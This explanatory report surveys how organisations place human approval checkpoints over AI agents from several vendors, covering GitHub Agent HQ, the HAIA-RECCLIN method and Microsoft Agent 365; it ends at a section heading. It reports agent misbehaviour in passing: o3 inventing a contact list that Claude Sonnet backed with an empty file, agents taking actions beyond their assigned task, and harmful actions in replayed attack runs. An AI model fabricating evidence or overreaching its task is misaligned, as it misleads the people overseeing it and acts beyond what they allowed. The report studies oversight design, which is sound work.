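# Human oversight checkpoints across several AI platforms

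## What is a human checkpoint, and what changes when it covers several AI platforms?

A human checkpoint is a defined point in a piece of work at which a person must examine what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, and decide whether to accept it. The person decides before the result takes effect or soon afterwards. For example, a hospital has a checkpoint if it requires a radiologist to confirm an AI tool's finding before it enters the patient's record, but not if a radiologist might just happen to notice a wrong finding, because then nobody has a duty to look.

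People often call this kind of arrangement a "human in the loop". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation, the human is the operator who prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, it is the person who authorises a consequential act, and in machine learning, it is the person whose responses become training data. With today's AI systems, one person tends to fill these roles, and is often also the user trying to get a job done.

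Most large organisations have to supervise AI systems from more than one vendor. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found that 27% of the largest companies ran a single primary platform, roughly half kept a small list of approved tools, and 44% had added at least one platform in the past year. *Companies spread AI across multiple models amid failures* (Knowles, 2026) reported data from the monitoring firm Datadog showing that 69% of companies run three or more AI models in live use. This is weaker evidence that companies use several vendors, since all three models may come from the same one.

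### From the model to the governance layer

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text, so it needs other software to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with a harness and a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, such as a mailbox or a database. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, so the system can plan a step, take it, observe what happened and plan again. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent by this definition because it has no such loop.

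The harness also contains any approval checkpoints the agent has. When the model proposes to delete a file, the harness can pause the action and show a person a permission prompt, which is a request to approve that one action. The prompt is therefore part of one vendor's software, and whoever answers it sees only the information available to that software.

An AI platform is a vendor's system as an organisation uses it, consisting of the model, the software around it and the permission settings. Two platforms can run the same model under different permissions, and one platform can offer several models. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, offers models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides the supply chain more finely, distinguishing model developers, platform providers,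 tool providers and the firms that assemble the finished application. The organisation that deploys the application remains accountable for what its agents do, whoever built them.

A governance layer is the set of rules, checkpoints and records that sits above the individual platforms and applies to all of them. Whether an organisation can have one depends on which agents it has authority over. Reid and colleagues use the term "singular governance" for a system in which one organisation has authority over every agent, including those a vendor runs on its behalf. Even with that authority, the organisation may not be able to see everything the agents do. IMDA warns that outside parties' agents can be hard to observe and control, and advises organisations to ask for logs of tool calls and access history. If a vendor cannot supply them, the organisation should look for another product or narrow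 the use. Once a customer replies through their own agent, part of the system is outside the organisation's authority.

IMDA uses "checkpoints" to mean steps that need human approval. Its examples include edits to sensitive data, irreversible actions (such as sending a message or making a payment), and behaviour outside an agent's normal pattern. Users may also set their own limits, such as a cap on purchases. Engineers, and sometimes Reid and colleagues, also use the word for a saved state that a system can return to after a fault, which doesn't require a person.

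*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it. The agent requests approval, and the operation waits. Approval lets it continue, and rejection ends it. If nobody answers in time, the operation ends or stays on hold, depending on the organisation's settings. If the work went ahead whenever the reviewer failed to respond, the system would only notify the reviewer and would not be a checkpoint.

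### Control and oversight

Checkpoints also differ in when the person acts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) sorts methods of supervision into those that apply before a system operates, while it operates and afterwards. For a single action, this means an approver who must say yes before it happens (human in the loop), a supervisor who watches and can step in (human on the loop), or a reviewer who examines it afterwards (human after the loop).

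Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which laws and company policies often treat as synonyms. Control is operational, comes before or during operation, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair them or give people a reason to prevent them. Manheim and Homewood class adversarial testing before launch as oversight, so timing alone does not distinguish the two. They add that such preventive oversight ultimately needs a control to act on what it finds. They use "supervision" to cover both control and oversight.

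By these definitions, a person who must approve a payment before an agent makes it exercises control, while someone who reads last month's payment log exercises oversight. The EU's AI Act includes the power to intervene and override in "human oversight", so the same checkpoint can be called control in one document and oversight in another.

Approval beforehand needs a person with the time and knowledge to judge, or it becomes a formality. Live supervision needs a system slow enough for a person to follow, which a car's fuel injection, for example, is not. Review afterwards depends on finding the fault and being able to undo it. A bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer if it catches the fraud soon enough, but retracting a letter that a customer has already read is harder.

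Whether a human check counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is only the machinery, the inspector stands outside it and oversees it. If the system includes the inspector, it has a human in the loop and the inspection is a control. Manheim and Homewood treat the choice as one for management, but one that can affect how people run the system in practice. The same difficulty arises with several AI platforms, because a company that treats each vendor's product as a separate system may have an owner for every product but none for the connections between them.

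### Monitoring, deciding and intervening

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use "oversight" more broadly, to include stopping an output before it does harm. They define it as a deliberate activity, so somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer is weak evidence that oversight works.

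They also describe the steps of the overseer's work, which are to monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to act, and intervene. The intervention changes the situation, so the overseer starts monitoring again. One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. Over a longer period, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans. If the tool keeps failing on one kind of case, the clinical lead can suspend it for that use and report the problem to the vendor. The radiologist both uses the tool and oversees it, so one person can hold both roles.

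Monitoring and intervention can fail separately. A person may see a fault but lack the authority, skill or technical means to act on it, or may have the power to stop the work but no information showing that they should. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant signs are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". The signs are likely to be fragmented when work passes through several vendors' products, unless somebody brings them together. Even then, whether the reviewer notices them depends more on the reviewer than on the systems.

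### Three ways to combine platforms

In the simplest arrangement, several models do the same task and a person compares the results. Microsoft's Model Council, for example, sends one research question to GPT and Claude at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds that the other doesn't. The person can then see disagreements that a single answer would not reveal. Agreement is harder to interpret, because two models can make the same mistake.

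Another arrangement has one system draft, others check, and a person sign. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude* describes a mode in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and sound citations before delivery. If the software shows each objection beside the passage it concerns, the person who signs can ask whether the drafting system dealt with it. If the software merges the corrections into the text, the signer gets a cleaner document but can't see what was in dispute.

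Both of these Microsoft features combine models from different companies inside one platform, and Microsoft decides what the user sees side by side. An organisation that wants a side-by-side view across separate platforms has to build it or buy a tool that provides it.

The remaining arrangement gives different platforms different jobs under common rules. One might sort incoming requests, another assess them, and a third carry out the decision. The danger is in the handoffs between platforms. Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate but incomplete request, and the booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, so the contractor gets a business-class fare from the wrong airport. Neither agent's log may show an error, because each did what its input suggested. Someone has to compare the booking with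 the original request to find the fault, and Reid and colleagues list having no agent assigned to do this as a separate risk. They also point out that there may be no single record of everything that happened. A person at a shared checkpoint can see the request, the handoffs and the result together.

This division of labour is not yet common practice. In their consultations up to mid-2026, Reid and colleagues had not seen organisations deliberately connect different agents across several business functions, although some customer-facing systems passed work through a series of stages. Staff who copy one product's output into another create much the same chain by hand, often without anyone having designed it.

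### An insurer with three platforms

In an example with invented figures, a fictional insurer issues 1,000 claim letters a day, each telling a claimant what the company will pay and why. Of these, 100 contain an error, such as a wrong amount or a clause from the wrong policy. Platform A drafts the letters. Platforms B and C, from two other vendors, each check every draft. An agent on platform A then sends the letter and starts the payment.

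Probably few real insurers have gone this far. The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 companies in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, but most were still trying out the idea.

The example combines all the arrangements above. B and C perform the same check on A's draft, so a person can compare their verdicts. A's agent handles the separate job of sending and paying.

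Suppose that B accepts a letter and C objects to the amount, and each verdict is recorded in that platform's log. Platform A holds the draft and, if the insurer has switched the prompt on, asks whether the agent may send it. An employee who sees only A's prompt could approve a letter that C had marked as wrong. If A revises the draft in response to C, B's acceptance refers to an older version, but B's log doesn't show this. A checkpoint over all three platforms would show the same person the claim file, the current letter, both verdicts and the pending payment.

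The insurer has to make three design choices before building such a checkpoint. One is where to place it. A person could step in when the draft is ready, when the two checks have come back, just before the agent sends the letter, or between the letter and the payment. They could also review letters afterwards. At any of these points, they could look at all 1,000 letters or only some.

Stop authority is the recognised right and the technical power to halt the work. The insurer must decide who may hold back a single letter, who may pause the whole run and who may shut down platform A. It must also know whether a stop would halt a payment the agent has already started.

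The record will also be split among three vendors' logs, each in its own format and covering only that vendor's part of the work. The insurer must decide what else to keep so that, if a claimant disputes a letter six months later, someone can establish which version B and C checked, what was on the reviewer's screen, and who released the payment.

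## How do existing multi-platform schemes work?

An organisation like the insurer could build on existing schemes. Software teams use GitHub's Agent HQ to assign tasks to coding agents from competing companies and review the results in one place. Basil Puglisi, an American consultant, has written a method called HAIA-RECCLIN, in which a person resolves conflicts between the outputs of several AI systems. Microsoft sells Agent 365, an administrative tool for tracking a company's agents, including those built by other firms. The schemes differ most in what the person decides on, which may be a code change, a claim in a document, or whether an agent should be running.

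### GitHub's Agent HQ

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects in repositories, which hold each project's code and its history. Developers usually work on a separate copy of the main version, called a branch. When the work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Colleagues can read the changes line by line, comment on them, and approve them or ask for more work. This process is much older than AI agents, and Agent HQ applies it to their work too.

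When GitHub launched Agent HQ in 2025, VentureBeat reported that it would include agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Cognition and xAI. In February 2026, GitHub added Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex alongside its own Copilot in a public preview, which lets customers use features that may still change (GitHub, 2026).

An example adapted from GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control* shows how a task moves through the system. Users of a website see an "invalid token" error after 30 minutes, although their logins should last an hour. A developer writes this up as an issue (an entry in the project's list of things to fix) and assigns it to Copilot, Claude or Codex. The developer can do this only if somebody has switched the agent on. On the Copilot Business plan, GitHub requires an administrator to do this twice, once for the enterprise and once for the organisation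 within it. The developer may also assign the issue to several agents and compare their solutions, but then has more code to read.

The agent then works alone for a few minutes to an hour. According to VentureBeat, it runs in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) behind a firewall and can save changes only to designated branches, so Claude can't write its login fix directly into the main version. The firewall is meant to stop a misbehaving agent from sending data outside, but customers can turn it off.

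The developer can watch the work or come back when it is finished. GitHub's guide for Copilot users explains how to follow the session log and pause, redirect or restart the agent. The log often shows what the agent plans to do before it acts. If Copilot plans to rebuild the entire login system to fix one timeout, the developer can stop it and narrow the instruction. VentureBeat also describes a planning mode in which Copilot asks questions and proposes steps before anyone writes code. This optional mode adds a plan approval near the start of the work.

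Before the agent finalises its pull request, GitHub automatically scans the new code for security flaws, checks any outside software the agent has added against a database of known vulnerabilities, and searches for passwords and access keys left in the text. If these checks find a problem, the agent tries to fix it, so the reviewer may see only the repaired version unless they look back through the session. GitHub extended the checks from Copilot to Claude and Codex in June 2026 (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026).

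GitHub says in the same announcement that the checks have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It doesn't say how many flaws they missed, so the number is weak evidence of how safe the remaining code is. GitHub also says the change helps ensure that every line of agent-written code gets the same checks. The checks are on by default, but each repository's settings determine which tools run.

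When the agent finishes, it asks the person who assigned the task to review the pull request. GitHub advises that person to read the session log for signs that the agent misunderstood the request, then look at the changed files and the test results. If the login fix also changed a configuration file that other services share, the developer can leave a comment addressed to Claude asking it to undo that part. Claude revises the code, and the developer reviews it again.

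Each repository's settings determine whether anyone must approve the code before it is merged into the main version. GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* describes the agent's request for a review, but sets out no rule requiring approval before the merge. Administrators can require a certain number of approvals through branch protection, a separate and long-standing GitHub setting. If they haven't switched it on, a developer with the right permissions can merge Claude's fix with little or no review. The developer who asked for the fix may also be the only person who reviews it, so an organisation that wants a second opinion has to require one.

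If nobody answers the review request, the pull request usually stays open and the main version doesn't change. This meets the previous section's condition that silence must not count as approval. However, an organisation can lose this protection if it configures its repository to merge automatically once the tests pass.

Administrators control access through what GitHub calls the Agent Control Plane, where they choose which agents people may use, set policies and find the audit log. They can also specify which models are permitted, according to GitHub's *Pick your agent*. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex as a GitHub Coding Agent* that in April 2026 GitHub began letting enterprise administrators enable cloud agents by custom property, a label that each enterprise defines for itself.

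The session log shows what the agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. The pull request keeps the proposed changes, comments and test results, and the audit log lists the agent's actions on the account. Claude and Codex each act through connecting software called a GitHub App. Their actions appear in the audit log, but the apps don't appear in the account's list of installed apps, so an administrator who checks only that list would miss them.

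The common policies also cover only GitHub's own service. They don't apply to agents that run locally in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor with separate settings. A developer could have a local agent write the login fix and then submit the code under their own name. Rules about which agents people may use wouldn't catch this code, but a required approval on the main branch would, because it applies to every change, whoever or whatever wrote it.

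By June 2026, the automatic security checks for Claude and Codex had left preview, but GitHub's documentation still described the agents themselves as a public preview. The documentation covered those two outside agents but none yet from Google, Cognition or xAI.

### HAIA-RECCLIN and checkpoint-based governance

A person could follow Puglisi's scheme with ordinary chatbot subscriptions. It grew out of his own writing, for which he used ChatGPT as a central hub, Perplexity to verify claims, Claude for nuance and clarity, Gemini for multimedia, and Grok for recent events. HAIA stands for "Human Artificial Intelligence Assistant", and RECCLIN is formed from the initials of seven roles.

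*The Haia Recclin Model*, a white paper by Puglisi, describes seven roles. It is hosted on Anthropic's Claude website under a notice that the content is user-generated and unverified. The Researcher finds sources, the Calculator checks figures, and the Editor shapes the draft. The Coder handles scripts and formatting, the Ideator suggests other approaches, and the Liaison explains the results to the people who need them. The Navigator looks for contradictions and missing context, and keeps a record of minority views. A person or an AI system can fill each role.

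In the fullest version, five AI systems answer the same question. If at least three independently reach the same answer, that answer becomes a preliminary finding for a person to review. If systems contradict each other, the Navigator sends the question to a tiebreaker, usually Perplexity for factual matters and Grok for current events. If the conflict continues, a person decides whether to approve an answer, ask for another attempt or label the result provisional. All participating systems then check the draft against rules the person has set, and the person makes the final decision.

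Puglisi's example is a charity deciding whether to close a community centre that few people visit. The system in the Calculator role recommends closure for efficiency. The person in charge keeps the centre open because the charity has a duty to isolated older people. The log records the decision, the reason for the override, a plan for mobile outreach and a review date. A later reader can see that the charity knew the efficiency case for closure and had a reason to keep the centre open.

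Puglisi calls the rule behind this checkpoint-based governance. It requires a person to decide at every consequential point and to record dissent. Puglisi's *The Other AI*, a series of podcast notes, applies the rule to Perplexity's Model Council, which sends a question to Claude, GPT and Gemini. Unlike Microsoft's feature of the same name, it merges the answers into one before anybody reads them. Puglisi objects that nobody is accountable for what the merging step leaves out or changes. The same objection applies to his own arrangement whenever ChatGPT, as the hub, summarises the other systems' answers. The person can avoid the problem by reading the originals, but that takes more time.

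The method requires a human decision, but somebody can still send a document without following it. Puglisi has published a specification for software that would help by passing questions to the AI systems, collecting their answers, pausing for the person's decision and logging what happened. The software wouldn't judge the answers itself. It would also link the records using hashes, short codes calculated from each record's contents, so that later tampering would show. An organisation would still have to build the software into its work and stop people from bypassing it.

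A companion protocol for documenting decisions distinguishes a "corrective override", in which the person changes the outcome, from a "checkpoint confirmation", in which they accept it. Puglisi presents this as a way to tell people who governed from people who rubber-stamped, but the labels alone aren't enough to do that, because a reviewer may study a correct answer for an hour and confirm it, or make a trivial change to a wrong one and log an override.

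Puglisi reports that the scheme shortened research work by 25–40% and led to 30% fewer hallucinated claims (invented facts) than a single AI system. It isn't clear how he measured the reduction in hallucinated claims. In one passage of the white paper, he defines a hallucinated claim as a fact that still can't be traced after a check against two sources. In another, he derives a reduction of roughly 30% from feedback by the AI platforms, some of which gave numerical scores and others academic grades.

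The white paper also refers to more than 900 documented applications dating back to 2009. About 600 are early blog posts, and more than 100 are later experiments that used only ChatGPT. Only the remainder, perhaps a couple of hundred, could provide evidence about several AI systems working together.

The one direct test in the white paper gave five AI systems a single prompt, which asked for a white paper of at least 20 pages. Claude, Grok and Gemini each wrote between 3,800 and 5,100 words. ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote 1,200 to 1,300 words, despite an instruction not to summarise. Puglisi combined the drafts, totalling 14,657 words, into a final version of 9,790 words, and describes the result as a 33% gain in efficiency with no loss of quality. The 33% is the reduction in length and doesn't show how long the work took or whether the final version was more accurate. Puglisi judged the quality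 himself.

Puglisi also offers his book *Governing AI* (2025) as a demonstration. He produced it in six weeks with five AI platforms, logging 28 major checkpoint decisions and 26 dissenting opinions. This is some evidence that one determined person can keep such a log through a long project. The book can't show that the checkpoints improved the text, because there was no comparable book written without the method. All seven endorsements in a bookseller's listing come from AI systems, including the five that helped write the book.

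In Puglisi's test with nine AI platforms, eight agreed on the same wrong answer and only the ninth was right. He takes this as an argument for using a variety of systems, since one system alone would probably have given the wrong answer with nothing to contradict it. But the result also counts against his scheme's majority rule, which would have given the person the wrong answer as the preliminary finding and recorded the right one as a dissent. The outcome would then have depended on whether the person read the dissent and recognised that it was correct.

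In another case, several AI systems missed the "evocative audit" during months of review, though Puglisi now considers the concept fundamental to his manuscript. It is Joy Buolamwini's term for combining people's experience of an algorithm's harm with evidence of how the algorithm fails. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru pointed it out in three sentences on LinkedIn. A person at a checkpoint decides based on the material they are given, and the material from Puglisi's platforms did not include this concept.

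The white paper also describes outside research inconsistently. Its summary cites research in *Nature* as showing that humans working with several AI systems outperform single models, but a later passage describes such teams as useful in some cases and often worse than the best individual performer. Puglisi does identify a proper test of his method, which is to compare it with one AI system that repeatedly revises its work using the same total resources. He also asks others to replicate his results, but nobody else appears to have published a test of the scheme.

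### Microsoft Agent 365

A large company may not know which AI agents it has, which is a more basic problem than how to review their work. Microsoft Agent 365 mainly addresses this problem. It is what the industry calls a control plane, a place where administrators set rules for systems that do their work elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) announced it in November 2025 for agents built on its own platforms, open-source software or other companies' platforms. It became generally available on 1 May 2026.

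Its central part is a registry of agents. According to Microsoft, each entry includes the agent's name, publisher, platform and owner, the data and tools it can reach, its permissions and how much people use it. The registry covers agents from Microsoft and its partners as well as those a customer has built. Administrators can monitor the agents and enforce policies on them. The system also connects to Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, which audits what the agents do.

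If an agent starts sending customers the wrong form, an administrator can use these functions to look up who owns the agent and which data it can read. Without a registry, finding the owner could take longer than fixing the fault.

Microsoft's promotional language goes further, promising in its 2025 announcement that administrators can track every agent in the organisation, "eliminating blind spots". A registry can do that only if it includes every agent. For agents that run in other companies' clouds, that depends on a feature that copies their details into the registry. This feature was only entering public preview in May 2026, according to *What Is Agent 365 and Why Enterprises Can’t Afford to Wait*, a post by the cloud services company Atmosera. Microsoft (2026) itself warned, when the product became generally available, that agents often operate outside the view of the teams responsible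 for their risks. This makes a registry useful, but it also gives reason to doubt that any registry is complete.

Pentyala (2026) explains in *Microsoft Agent 365* that when an administrator blocks an agent, people in the organisation can no longer install or use it, and it is removed from those who already have it. For agents made with Copilot Studio or Agent Builder, two of Microsoft's construction tools, the block applies in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Teams, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 applications. For agents made with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, it applies only in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. An agent that people also reach in some other way may therefore keep working after the block.

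The insurer could use Agent 365 to record who owns the drafting agent on platform A and what data it may read. The registry could also list the agents on platforms B and C if their details were imported from their vendors' clouds. But if the agent on C flagged the amount in one claimant's letter, neither the registry nor the block would send that letter to a claims handler or hold back its payment, because both act on whole agents. The insurer would need a separate checkpoint in the claims process. *AIGA* (2026), a draft internet protocol, aims to combine control of whole agents with control of individual actions, and would require real-time approval for each critical operation.

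### The schemes compared

The table separates decisions that the software enforces from those that depend on people following a rule.

| Scheme | What it covers | Where a person decides | Does the decision bind? | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agent HQ | Code that Copilot, Claude and Codex write within GitHub. Its policies leave out local agents in Visual Studio Code. | An administrator enables each agent. A developer reviews the pull request and merges it. | Nobody can assign work to an agent that is switched off. Approval before merging binds only if the repository requires it. | Session logs, the pull request with its comments and test results, and an audit log of the agents' actions |
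| HAIA-RECCLIN | Research, writing and decisions for which a person consults several AI systems | At consequential points, when the systems still disagree after a tiebreak, and before any final output | The method requires it, but no software enforces it unless the user adds some. | Why the user chose each system, how they settled conflicts, minority views, and the reasons for human overrides |
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Agents in the company's registry, including some that other firms built | An administrator sets an agent's permissions and policies, or blocks it. | A block binds in the Microsoft applications it reaches, which for SharePoint and Foundry agents means only Copilot Chat. | A registry entry for each agent, and an audit of its activity |

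## Where in the work should the checkpoints go?

A person can step in when an agent proposes a plan, before each action, when one platform hands work to another, before the result is released, or after it has taken effect. Besides approval beforehand and review afterwards, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes escalation, in which the agent works alone until a risk signal brings in a person. An organisation can combine these approaches.

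### Approving the plan

Plan approval comes before the agent has done anything, so catching a misunderstanding of the task at this point wastes the least work. Reviewers can also see whether the plan uses unnecessary data or leaves out a step, such as checking whether an insurance policy was in force.

Mistakes in the plan tend to persist. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent planned the work, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the earlier errors. This is a good reason to have a person check the plan, although it doesn't show that people would recognise a flawed one.

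The reviewer needs to see the original request beside the plan, along with the data and tools the agent will use and any irreversible steps. The agent stops for review only once, but the whole task is on hold until the reviewer responds. If the agent finishes its plan at six in the evening, after the reviewer has gone home, the task waits until morning.

A reasonable plan can still produce a wrong result. For example, an AI preparing a claim letter might plan to find the policy, calculate the payment and write to the claimant, but get the payment wrong. Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, has one checkpoint at the plan and another at the pull request, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

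### Approving each action

A permission prompt can catch errors that appear only when the agent fills in the details, such as a wrong recipient or a delete command aimed at the wrong folder. It is much less useful when the agent has picked up a wrong fact earlier, because the action may look correct given that fact.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends that an approval screen describe the action in plain language, show how hard it would be to undo, and give the agent's reason for it. The reviewer should be able to change the details as well as approve or reject the action. For a payment, the screen would need to show at least the payee, the amount and the related claim.

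The delay recurs with every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven and spent 142 seconds on approvals, roughly eight seconds per action. But these participants were already at the screen. In an office, the agent also has to wait for somebody to notice the prompt.

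Some products ask for approval less often. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can automatically approve operations inside its sandbox and interrupt the user only when an operation would go outside it.

### Rejection rates and detection rates

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users to approve both plans and individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. It also thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands that a careful reviewer would approve too.

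A rejection rate is the share of all items that the reviewer rejects. A detection rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects, so calculating it requires knowing which items were faulty. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 prompts and reject 30, a rejection rate of 3%. The first reviewer's queue contained 30 dangerous commands, and they rejected exactly those, a detection rate of 100%. The second reviewer's queue contained 200 dangerous commands, and they rejected 20 of those and 10 harmless ones, a detection rate of 10%.

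The 39% is no easier to interpret, since a user may turn down a good plan because they have changed their mind or prefer another approach. The gap between the two figures suggests that people engage more with plans, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats the rejection rate as one piece of evidence, alongside how long reviewers take and how often they edit a proposal. It also describes tests with seeded errors, in which the organisation deliberately puts wrong proposals into the queue and blocks them before they can take effect. The organisation can then count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic planted a dangerous command this way in an experiment with 1,053 testers.

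Even then, the tester has to decide what counts as an error. In Yan's experiment, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but some participants may have thought it was a good idea.

### Handoffs and the task verification gap

Checking each component separately can leave the work as a whole unchecked. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap. Each agent's work passes a check against the instruction that agent received, but nobody compares the final result with what the user originally asked for. The misbooked trip to Sydney is an example, and a second check against the same incomplete request would have missed the error too.

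A checkpoint at the handoff can catch missing or altered information before the next platform starts work. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in fixed fields instead of writing free text. A claims agent, for example, would pass on the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. In the Sydney example, the fields for departure airport and cabin class would be empty, so the booking agent would stop and ask. Software can make this check almost instantly, so a person only needs to review the cases that fail.

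Reid and colleagues suggest giving the people who supervise the work a readable record of each handoff, with the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the task and the relevant context. If every vendor's platform produces records in the same format, a reviewer can follow a case without learning each vendor's log format. The original request also has to stay with the record to close the task verification gap, because a summary of the request may already contain the error.

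A complete record can still be wrong. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

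A form that recorded only whether a contact list was attached would not have helped, so Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each item and on what evidence. They also cite research attributing about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. Handoffs deserve attention, but most of the failures in that research had other causes.

### Releasing the result

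The release of the final output is the organisation's last chance to keep an error from reaching anyone outside. It is also a natural place to close the task verification gap, since a reviewer can compare the finished work with the request. The reviewer needs the request, the finished work, any objections that the checking systems raised, and any changes made since those checks.

A checkpoint at the end of the work can, in principle, catch an error from any earlier stage. But if the finished work is, for example, a letter stating an amount, the letter may not show how that amount was reached, and a reviewer who sees only the letter can check little beyond its wording. The review also delays work that is already complete, and a rejection may send the case back to the beginning.

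### Reviewing a sample afterwards

Sampled review does not delay the result. The reviewer needs the full record of the case and of what happened next. They must also be able to reopen the decision, correct it and search for other cases with the same fault.

Reviewing a random sample works better for repeated faults than for isolated ones. If an insurer sends 1,000 letters a day, 100 of them with errors, a random sample of 100 letters will contain about 10 of the errors. Even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 90 or so. But if one outdated template has spoiled 10 letters, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 65%, and finding one lets the insurer look for the rest.

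### The three-level rule

An agent that asks for approval too rarely can do permanent damage, but too many prompts cause approval fatigue. Roitman recommends tiered approval to avoid that fatigue. Under a three-level rule, the agent proceeds with some actions on its own. It proceeds with others but notifies a person, who has a set time to cancel or reverse them. It waits for approval before taking the rest.

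Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. A person would review actions that are irreversible, high-impact, low-confidence or new to the system, and any that affect someone outside the organisation.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for deciding what to automate, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because an error that people can undo is only a setback. But "reversible" needs a strict definition. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration. The system must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A saved copy of a file meets only the first requirement, and restoring it may erase work that a colleague has done since.

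*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself, regardless of who authorises it. An organisation therefore can't use a manager's approval as a substitute for a backup.

Outside effects matter because they can be hard to undo. For example, people may remember a message they have read even after it is deleted. Novelty matters even when mistakes are easy to correct, because people may not notice them. When the insurer handles its first claims under a new type of policy, it has no past results to show that the system handles them well.

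*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workflows, uses a similar division. By default, its agent can read logs and change files in the user's own project without asking, but it always asks before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Organisations can also reserve approval for much more serious actions. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* gives the examples of permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

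Some actions will be hard to classify. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people work alongside web-browsing agents, uses a model to decide which actions need a person's approval. Its instructions require approval for sending an email, making a purchase, or when it is unclear whether approval is needed, but not for an ordinary web search. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes another option, which is to block forbidden actions first, allow the safe ones, and send the rest to a person.

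An organisation with several platforms has to make these classifications itself. Waghmare and Sufi studied 481 tools that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. They compared the labels developers can give these tools, such as read-only or destructive, with ratings in their own registry, and found that the two would lead to different approval decisions for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the registry and 41 only under the labels. The registry is still a draft, and when Sufi reviewed 148 of its ratings with AI assistance, he agreed with 75. Still, if each platform follows its own labels, the same kind of payment may wait for approval on one platform and go straight through on another.

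The rule also interrupts harmless work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their software would have asked for approval. It would have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about 1.6 times per run. It would also have asked about the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes data, would have asked almost as often overall but would have asked about the harmful action in only 18 of those attacks. The difference arose entirely because the first rule treats web requests as a possible way to leak data. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions.

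People may also undo the benefit by choosing to be asked about most actions. One group in Yan's experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who approved everything individually. Participants were asked about most of the overreaching actions that went through, and approved them. The groups were small, and some people joined the standing-rules group later without random assignment, so the reason for the difference is uncertain.

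### What deployed systems do

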